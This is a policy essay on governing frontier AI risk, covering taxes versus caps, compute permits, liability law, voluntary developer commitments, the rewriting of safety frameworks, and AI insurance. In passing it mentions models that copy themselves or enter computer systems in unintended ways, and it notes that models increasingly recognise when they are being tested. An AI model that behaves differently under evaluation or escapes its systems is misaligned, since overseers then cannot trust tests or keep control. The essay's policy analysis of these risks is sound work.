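Liability and taxes put a price on risk and let companies decide how much of it to create, while a limit sets the amount directly. A regulator that knew everything could reach the same result with either. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) showed that the choice matters because regulators do not know what it costs companies to comply.

A regulator that wants to control the total computing power used for high-risk training could charge a fee or set a cap. If each unit of computing power adds $10 million of expected harm, a fee of $10 million per unit is right no matter how profitable training turns out to be. A cap of 90 units, however, could block a training run worth much more than the harm it does.

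Now suppose that harm is small up to 100 units and disastrous beyond that. The regulator sets the same fee because it expects companies to use 90 units. Training proves more profitable than expected, so companies use 120 and pay the fee. A cap of 90 would have kept them below the threshold.

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices over limits is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

The formula applies to a good such as clean air or, here, safety. In it, σ² is the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of an extra unit of safety, C″ measures how quickly that cost rises as companies supply more safety, and B″, which is negative, measures how quickly the benefit of an extra unit falls. If C″ is 2 and B″ is −1, Δ is σ²/8, so a price works better. If B″ is −6 instead, the benefit of an extra unit falls sharply around the target, Δ is −σ²/2, and a limit works better.

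The formula is an approximation for modest uncertainty, but Weitzman reaches the same conclusion for cases with abrupt thresholds. His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. The government does better to order that number, even if some of the planes are expensive, because offering a price per flight could bring too few planes, which would be a disaster.

Price incentives have an advantage when many companies face different costs of cutting risk, because those with the lowest costs then cut the most. Frontier developers are few and use similar technology, so this advantage is probably small.

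Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman allows the tax only a single fixed rate. A government could instead set a rate that rises with harm and jumps at the threshold. A limit is a crude version of such a tax, with a rate of zero below the threshold and a prohibitively high rate above it, so a well-designed tax should do at least as well. They add that to set this tax, the government needs to know only the expected harm.

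This argument is persuasive as economics, but governments do not know the expected harm from frontier AI at each level of capability. Kaplow and Shavell also recognise a difficulty when harm depends on companies' combined actions. Each company's correct tax rate then depends on what the others do, and nobody knows it precisely until the end of the period. That delay is acceptable for sulphur emissions over a week, but not if crossing a threshold once is enough to cause a disaster.

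With tradable permits, the government caps the total amount of an activity, and companies buy and sell the right to a share of it. Christoph's 2026 essay *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak ones would need more permits for the same run. For example, a run using 10 units of computing power might need 8 permits with strong safeguards and 15 with weak ones. If a permit cost $100 million, strong safeguards would save the developer $700 million.

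Other permit schemes have different aims. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries would cap their production of computing hardware and robots, auction the permits and share the revenue among citizens. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping only the computation used to run models for consumers, to encourage efficiency. The cap excludes training by design, so it would do little about dangerous capabilities.

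Weitzman's argument supports a cap only if the cap applies to whatever causes the damage. Christoph concedes that compute is not harm, and that developers might split up their training runs to stay below the thresholds. Better training methods also produce more capable models from the same compute. Trading could make matters worse if the danger lies in a single model, because one company could buy half the permits and train a model far more dangerous than any other while the total stayed under the cap. Preventing that requires a limit on each model, which permits for total compute do not provide.

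The European Union's carbon market, which Christoph uses as a precedent, shows how long such a market can take to work. It launched in 2005 with too many permits, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. They had time to correct the mistake because a few years of excess emissions, though harmful, did not cause an immediate catastrophe.

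### Which laws does a market need first?

A permit market needs a law to set the cap, because without a cap there is nothing to trade. Other market-based measures also need law, though less obviously. A developer that expects to owe no damages has no reason to insure against them. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability standards, which only governments can supply. Auditors need a standard to check a company against and a right to see its records. Investors need information they can compare across companies, which is why Tomei and colleagues base their case for market governance on standardised disclosure. They also say that a robust insurance market still requires legal, regulatory and scientific changes.

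One reply is that much of this law already exists. Hadfield and Freedman themselves note that tort law imposes a duty of reasonable care, and that plaintiffs are already suing developers over chatbots' role in self-harm. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that many frontier developers may already be open to negligence claims. A court could treat the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework as evidence of reasonable practice. That framework calls for a plan to halt any system that poses unacceptable risk, and many companies appear to have no such plan. Plaintiffs could use a company's own safety promises against it in the same way, so a voluntary commitment may have some legal effect.

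This reply is largely right for ordinary harm. Courts can hear a claim about a chatbot without waiting for an AI statute, and insurers can learn from the results. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a panel whose participants praised courts for adapting to new technologies case by case. Participants also warned that judges often lack technical expertise, that rulings may differ between states, and that courts act only after the harm.

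The reply fails for catastrophic harm. Existing law offers no way to collect a trillion dollars from a company that has a tenth of that, and it rarely allows punitive damages as large as Weil's plan requires. Several members of Congress also want to strengthen the law. Senator Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). In October, Representative Trahan proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

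A markets-first approach therefore has to start with a short law if it is to deal with the largest risks. As *Keep the Future Human* argues, legislators can clarify liability for the riskiest systems immediately and let detailed safety standards develop later. The law should also require developers to record their tests and safety decisions, because plaintiffs, insurers and auditors would depend on those records. This duty is itself a mandate, though it would cost developers little. It has to apply before an accident, because nobody can later recover test results that the developer never recorded.

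## Do voluntary commitments hold, and do they delay binding rules?

Even a short liability law has to pass a legislature, whereas a government can obtain a promise much faster. Since 2023, developers have made safety promises to governments that cover much of what a law might require, including testing, audits and public reports. Promises work as a first measure only if companies keep them once doing so becomes expensive. They also do harm if they lead legislators to delay a law that will still be needed.

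### What developers have promised

In July 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and make AI-generated images and sound identifiable. The other commitments covered public reports, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

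The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presented these promises as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Within months, President Biden issued an executive order that used a defence production law to make developers report safety-test results to the government, as SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals* describes. President Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Nobody withdrew the promises, so in this case the voluntary measure outlived the compulsory one, which the next president could cancel because it rested on an executive order.

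At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, their central promise was to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop models that they could not keep within those limits. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework containing its if-then commitments.

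The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is one page long. Under the accord, internal controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification.

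The audit commitment is the most useful part of the Accord and also the vaguest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, limit the audit to a few minor risks, and still meet the commitment as fully as one that paid for a thorough investigation. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord's text does leave these points undefined. It is also unclear how much the Accord changed. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators.

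The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes softer wording for the last step, saying the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The first deadline has yet to pass, so there is no compliance record to judge.

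### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on the eight 2023 commitments, using what each company had published up to the end of 2024. The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the four researchers each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

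The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four.

| Joined | Average | Company scores |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 69% | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | 45% | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% |
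| July 2024 | 13% | Apple 13% |

The six best performers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores overstate the effect of the promises.

Companies did worst at protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, because it gives Palantir no points for this commitment in one place and full points in another. This also affects Palantir's total, which is 37% without those points.) Scores averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% for red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House's list, which included biological weapons and models that copy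 themselves. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

By contrast, all 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies earned those points because they made no models that produce either. The promises that matter most for catastrophic risk were among those with the least evidence that companies had kept them.

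A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

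The study therefore measures what outsiders could verify rather than what companies did. The result is still serious for a lightest-first rule, which depends on failure being visible. Asking the companies directly is not a reliable substitute. When the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, asked signatories about their progress, Amazon's staff replied that they were still waiting for information, about a year and a half after the company had signed.

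The researchers recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show a company had fulfilled it, suit the signatory's business, and require a public progress report, for example after six months. The Accord follows none of these recommendations. Its new dates make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor found anything.

### How developers rewrote their own frameworks

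The safety frameworks were more precise than the White House commitments, so changes to them are easier to see. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) implied that the company would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

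Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, went further and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of its rivals from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also wrote that a single company could hardly meet the most demanding safeguards alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. In return, it promised regular public reports on its models' risks.

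OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, adding a clause that allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause required OpenAI to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. The revision also removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI considered its usage rules a better way to deal with it.

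The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also warned that the company might apply its safeguards only if other developers adopted similar ones. The stated reason was that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole field uses them. Even if one company guards its model weights perfectly, thieves can still get a dangerous model by stealing an equally capable one from a rival.

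*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, concludes that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. That fairly describes what happened to the clauses on pausing and on rivals. But not every revision weakened a framework, and companies would have reason to promise very little if they could never correct a badly written safeguard.

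Developers have also held back products when it cost them money. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). These decisions show that developers can restrain themselves, but not that they would still do so if a rival were about to release a similar model.

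### Why one company's promise depends on another's

All three developers, in one form or another, cited their rivals' conduct as the reason for their caveats. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, and a competitor called Birch have each promised three months of outside testing before a release. The table shows what each would earn, in millions of dollars, with Alder's figure first.

| | Birch tests | Birch skips the test |
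|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | 100, 100 | 50, 90 |
| **Alder skips the test** | 90, 50 | 70, 70 |

If Birch tests, Alder earns more by testing too: $100 million instead of $90 million. If Birch skips the test, Alder would lose customers while it tested, so it earns more by skipping as well. Both companies would prefer that both test, but each will test only if it trusts the other to. With these figures, Alder tests only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Birch will.

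That confidence is harder to reach in a larger group. Suppose Alder is one of six signatories and suffers the same loss if any of the other five breaks its promise. Even if each of the five is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%, so Alder skips the test. A capable developer that never signed adds to the risk.

With an $11 million fine for skipping testing, Alder needs to be only 30% confident that Birch will test, down from two-thirds. If the fine exceeds $20 million, Alder tests regardless of what Birch does. If an auditor would catch only half of the breaches, the fine has to exceed $40 million to have the same effect.

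Public audits could work here even without a fine, because they would let each company see that the other was keeping its promise. But this depends on a company earning only $90 million if it skips the test alone. If being first to market raises that to $130 million, Alder earns more by skipping even when it is certain that Birch will test. Only a penalty above $30 million then makes both companies test regardless of what each expects the other to do.

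The developers' explanations fit the first version, in which everyone would test if everyone else did. If those explanations are sincere, companies should welcome a law that binds all of them equally. But a company in the second version has good reason to claim to be in the first.

### What the threat of a law adds

Governments can also influence a promise before a company makes it. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a company that negotiate while a law remains possible. Both compare the agreement with the law they expect, the company by what each would cost it and the regulator by what each would achieve. The agreement has to leave both parties at least as well off as they expect to be under the law.

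Suppose a law would require ten weeks of outside testing before a release. Each week is worth $30 million to society and costs the company $10 million under the law's fixed procedure, or $8 million if the company can choose its own method. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the company's expected cost is $50 million, so it will volunteer for up to about 6.3 weeks of testing. The government expects a net gain of $100 million from the law. A voluntary week yields a net gain of $22 million, so the government will accept as few as about 4.5 weeks instead.

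| Chance that the law passes | Least the government accepts | Most the company offers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 50% | 4.5 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| 90% | 8.2 weeks | 11.3 weeks |

The threat of legislation determines most of the result, and bargaining power determines where in the range the agreement falls. A strong threat can produce more testing than the law would have required, because voluntary testing is cheaper. Segerson and Miceli also let the regulator offer a subsidy for agreeing, but that costs public money, while a credible threat does not.

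The American record of 2026 broadly fits the model. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models before release. An early draft gave the government up to 90 days and the companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The final order allowed 30 and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. A government gives up most of its bargaining power when it rules out a law in advance, and on the day of the Accord Trump promised that the government would not limit the technology's development.

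However, developers may have signed the Accord partly because they feared further action by officials or the states. ARI reports that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold another model temporarily, despite having no licensing law. California, New York and Illinois had also passed laws on frontier AI.

### Can a promise prevent a law?

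A company that fears a law may voluntarily do just enough to prevent it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this with companies acting first and the public then deciding whether to campaign for regulation. Campaigning is expensive because people have to organise, study the issue and lobby.

Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. If companies voluntarily take precautions worth $60 million, the law would add $40 million, so people still campaign. If the precautions are worth $75 million, the law would add only $25 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so people don't campaign. Companies can therefore prevent the law by taking precautions worth slightly more than $70 million. If the campaign would cost $80 million, precautions worth slightly more than $20 million are enough.

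In this model, preventing the law does not hurt the public, because the companies' offer is worth at least the $70 million that people would have left after paying for a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues also found supporting evidence in American data on toxic chemicals. Emissions fell faster in states whose residents were more likely to belong to conservation groups, so the prospect of a campaign seems to have led companies to pollute less.

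The reassuring conclusion depends on people knowing what the voluntary precautions are worth. If they believe that a $20 million promise is worth $75 million, they will not campaign, and will end up $50 million worse off than if they had. This mistake seems easy to make about AI. When four researchers searched hundreds of documents for evidence on the 2023 commitments, they often could not tell whether a company had done what it promised.

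Two accounts suggest that the Accord served this purpose. Eastland describes it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules as public concern grew, weeks before an election in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose.

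But Trump's opposition also makes it hard to tell whether the Accord delayed binding rules. Congress was already deadlocked, so a federal law might have been just as far off without it. The Accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Several members of Congress continued to promote binding bills afterwards. The 2023 commitments are evidence that promises do not always delay laws, because compulsory reporting followed within months. The outcome depended on whether the government that obtained the promise also wanted a law.

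### The chemical industry's experience

Responsible Care is the best-studied case of an industry that promised to regulate itself. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. But in the early years no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel members that broke them.

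In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used government data on toxic emissions to compare the programme's members with other chemical companies. Their sample covered about 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms over roughly a decade. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had used membership to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

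*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later reached a similar result with a method meant to correct for initial differences between members and other firms. It examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The result for accidents was different. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company can learn from a shared code how to avoid losses it already wants to avoid, but the code does much less when the harm falls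 on others.

If frontier AI follows the same pattern, developers will be better at keeping promises that protect their own systems and reputation than promises that mainly protect strangers. The comparison is imperfect because there are only a handful of frontier developers, all under close public scrutiny, whereas a small chemical company could hide among hundreds of members. But chemical regulators could judge the programme against a public register of emissions, and no equivalent exists for the safety of AI models.

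### How a promise can turn into law

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as the first stage of regulation. A few developers try a precaution, others copy it, and it becomes normal practice. Courts then treat it as part of reasonable care, and legislators eventually write it into a statute they could not have drafted at the start.

The second step has a well-known precedent. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same logic, if three developers use an outside test, that could become evidence against a fourth that never promised to use one.

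Promises can also have a more direct legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive the public, and falsely claiming to have kept a safety promise might count as deception. Duball observes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would handle AI misuse.

This prospect gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. A plaintiff can easily show that a company broke a promise to pause training, but will struggle to show that it broke a promise to consider pausing in light of what rivals do. The rewritten frameworks are therefore weaker evidence in court as well as weaker commitments. Courts could still use the older versions as evidence of what developers once thought feasible.

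The final step is a statute that copies voluntary practice, which makes companies keep their safety promises but doesn't ensure that the promises are good enough. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now risks a fine, but it can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. ARI complained in July 2026 that no law in force required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

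Replacing a voluntary promise with a law can also be slow, even when everything needed to judge the promise is in place. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 185 grams per kilometre to 140 by 2008. The European Commission had said it would propose a law if they failed, and official tests measured every model. By 2008 the average was still about 154 grams. A 2009 law then set a target of 130 grams for 2015, with a fine for every gram above it. The industry met that target two years early, although part of the improvement appeared in laboratory tests but not on the road. It took 11 years to replace the promise with a law even though the promise had a number, a date, public measurement and a credible threat behind it, and of these four the Accord so far has only the dates.

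## How far can private insurance go?

A developer that breaks a promise to the public may lose only some goodwill, but if it breaks a promise to its insurer, the insurer may refuse to pay its claims. Once insurers have sold a policy, they also have their own reason to care about precautions, because fewer accidents mean they pay out less.

Insurers try to prevent losses as well as pay for them. They can charge careful customers less. Some American motor insurers offer discounts to drivers who agree to monitoring, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study in which the drivers who accepted became 30% safer. Insurers can also make cover conditional on a precaution, as cyber insurers do when they require a customer's staff to use two-factor authentication. Some insurers also inspect their customers. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers that covers US nuclear plants,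 sends its own engineers into the plants and adds a surcharge where they find problems.

Insurers also pay for research that no single customer would fund. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recount in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Car insurers later paid for crash tests and lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

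### When does insurance reduce harm?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard of being insured. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would gain from more demand for AI cover. He finished the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it.

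Trout first considers how careful a company would be without insurance. Suppose Alder has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, for which it would be liable. Spending $6 million would halve that chance and save $10 million in expected damages. If Alder's managers judge the risk correctly, they spend the money. If an insurer sells Alder full cover at a flat premium, they no longer have a reason to spend it, and expected harm rises from $10 million to $20 million.

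Now suppose the managers are overconfident and put the chance at 0.5%. They expect the precaution to save only $2.5 million, so they skip it. An insurer that knows the true risk would charge $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, ignoring its own costs and profit. If Alder bought this insurance, it would reduce the harm by taking the precaution, because spending $6 million would cut its premium by $10 million. But managers who think their expected loss is $5 million will not choose to pay even $10 million for cover. This is one reason Trout wants to make insurance compulsory.

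He finds several causes of carelessness in frontier AI besides the race for market share. Rivals can copy much of the safety research that a developer pays for. A serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, yet each company would prefer that the others paid to prevent it. Start-up founders also tend to be optimists, and the developer that moves fastest may well underestimate the danger most.

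Whether insurers correct any of this depends on how hard they try. Trout finds that they try hardest when they cover a few large customers with high limits (the most a policy will pay), because a single large loss would hurt them badly. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes increases that pollution, while insurance for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to reduce harm.

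Insurers can sometimes price a rare disaster with very little data. The premiums they charged nuclear plants around 1980 implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government study had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before 2001, American insurers usually included it in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. Trout attributes the difference to whether insurers had the risk in mind. When Covid-19 arrived, life insurers, who model epidemics, coped fairly well, but insurers that covered lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. He concludes that governments should have insurers work through AI disaster scenarios in advance. That seems worthwhile, but knowing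 about a risk is not enough, since insurers had hardly reacted to earlier terrorist attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The dispute over cyber insurance

In the example, the insurer knew Alder's true risk and could see whether Alder had taken the precaution. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on cyber insurance to argue that AI insurers will not be able to price cover to reward safer developers.

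Cyber insurers struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones because technology and attackers' methods kept changing. They relied on long annual questionnaires and rough proxies for risk, such as a customer's size and industry. Some also found lawyers a better investment than security. After a breach, these lawyers would stop outside investigators from sharing their findings, even with the breached company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may have lowered the insurer's costs, but it prevented the company from learning from the attack.

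*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports part of this criticism. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. But CSIS credits insurers' requirements with determining what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* links insurers' nervousness in the 2010s to the spread of two-factor authentication. Insurers seem to have spread a few basic precautions widely without becoming good at judging which customers were careful.

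Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes much of the history but thinks crude pricing is still useful. Suppose an insurer charges Alder $1 for each user, whatever its safeguards. Alder would pay $50 million for 50 million users and could save $10 million by serving 10 million fewer, so the premium discourages a rushed expansion. But Alder would save nothing by making its model safer, and a more careful rival would pay the same rate. Crude pricing therefore works like a tax on use, and the insurer must also impose conditions if it is to reward precautions.

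Trout is more hopeful about what insurers can learn. Insurers can attack a live model cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor, and cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously. But attacking a model only measures how readily it gives dangerous help, not how many people will seek that help or how much damage they would do with it. The results are also becoming less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

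The two sides are closer on lawyers. Trout accepts that insurers will sometimes hide harm instead of preventing it. His legal remedy is to require disclosure and impose strict liability for catastrophes, which would leave less to argue about in court. He sees California's SB 53 as a step forward on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that SB 53, unlike the bill the governor vetoed a year earlier, does not focus on assigning liability for harm, so California has adopted only the disclosure half of Trout's remedy.

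Trout also acknowledges that insurers find it harder to reduce losses that someone causes on purpose. Kidnap insurance, for example, can make its holder a more attractive target. This difficulty applies to two of Alder's three risks, the gang's cyberattack and the novice's pathogen, because both are deliberate misuse. Insurers have a better record with accidents, and the closest equivalent in AI is damage that an agent causes while doing an ordinary task.

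### What insurers offered in late 2026

Insurers sell policies written for AI, but only for small amounts. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. According to CSIS, the specialist market offers at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told reporters that the biggest developers would buy and could afford billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

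OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to people quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that the figure is disputed. At the time, Anthropic was using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement, which concerned pirated books rather than a catastrophe, was five times OpenAI's reported cover.

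Most existing cover for AI risk is accidental. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry falls under ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers are now trying to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

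A filed exclusion allows an insurer to exclude AI but does not require it to, and few insurers have done so so far. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere. EconoFact observes that exclusions may also be hard to apply, because an insurer may struggle to prove that AI was involved in a loss.

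Insurance already had gaps for catastrophes before these exclusions. Standard policies leave out war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Cyber policies usually leave out injuries and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. Some of the new AI policies are also narrow. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could apply to any frontier model, since even developers cannot fully explain how these models work.

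Insurers' main fear is that many customers will claim at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. One faulty update could therefore produce thousands of claims in the same week, and premiums from customers who had no accident cannot cover such a loss.

In the registration statement for its share offering, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the exposure. National Law Review, which quotes the passage, reports that Anthropic also told investors it might be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

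Long lists of risks are common in IPO filings, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes. Companies include everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast, but it matches what insurers and brokers say. It does not seem to have deterred investors, who reportedly ordered several times the shares available. Those investors, and any victims the company cannot pay, will bear the losses that insurers do not cover.

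Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, expect businesses to be able to buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Their forecast excludes weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control. For those risks, they look to special institutions, possibly including a state backstop.

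### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

A government could require developers to buy cover, but the effect would depend on the details. Trout compares two designs.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks |
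| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for the named risks |
| Captive insurers | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial rating | No minimum | High rating required |
| Likely seller | Several competing insurers | One mutual or forced pool |

He expects little from the broad design, although insurers would be happy to sell it. Several would compete for the new business, keep their coverage limits low and learn about the risk from claims. That approach is reasonable for chatbot errors, which are frequent and cheap enough to learn from. But insurers would have too many customers to study each one closely, and they would exclude catastrophes wherever that was legal.

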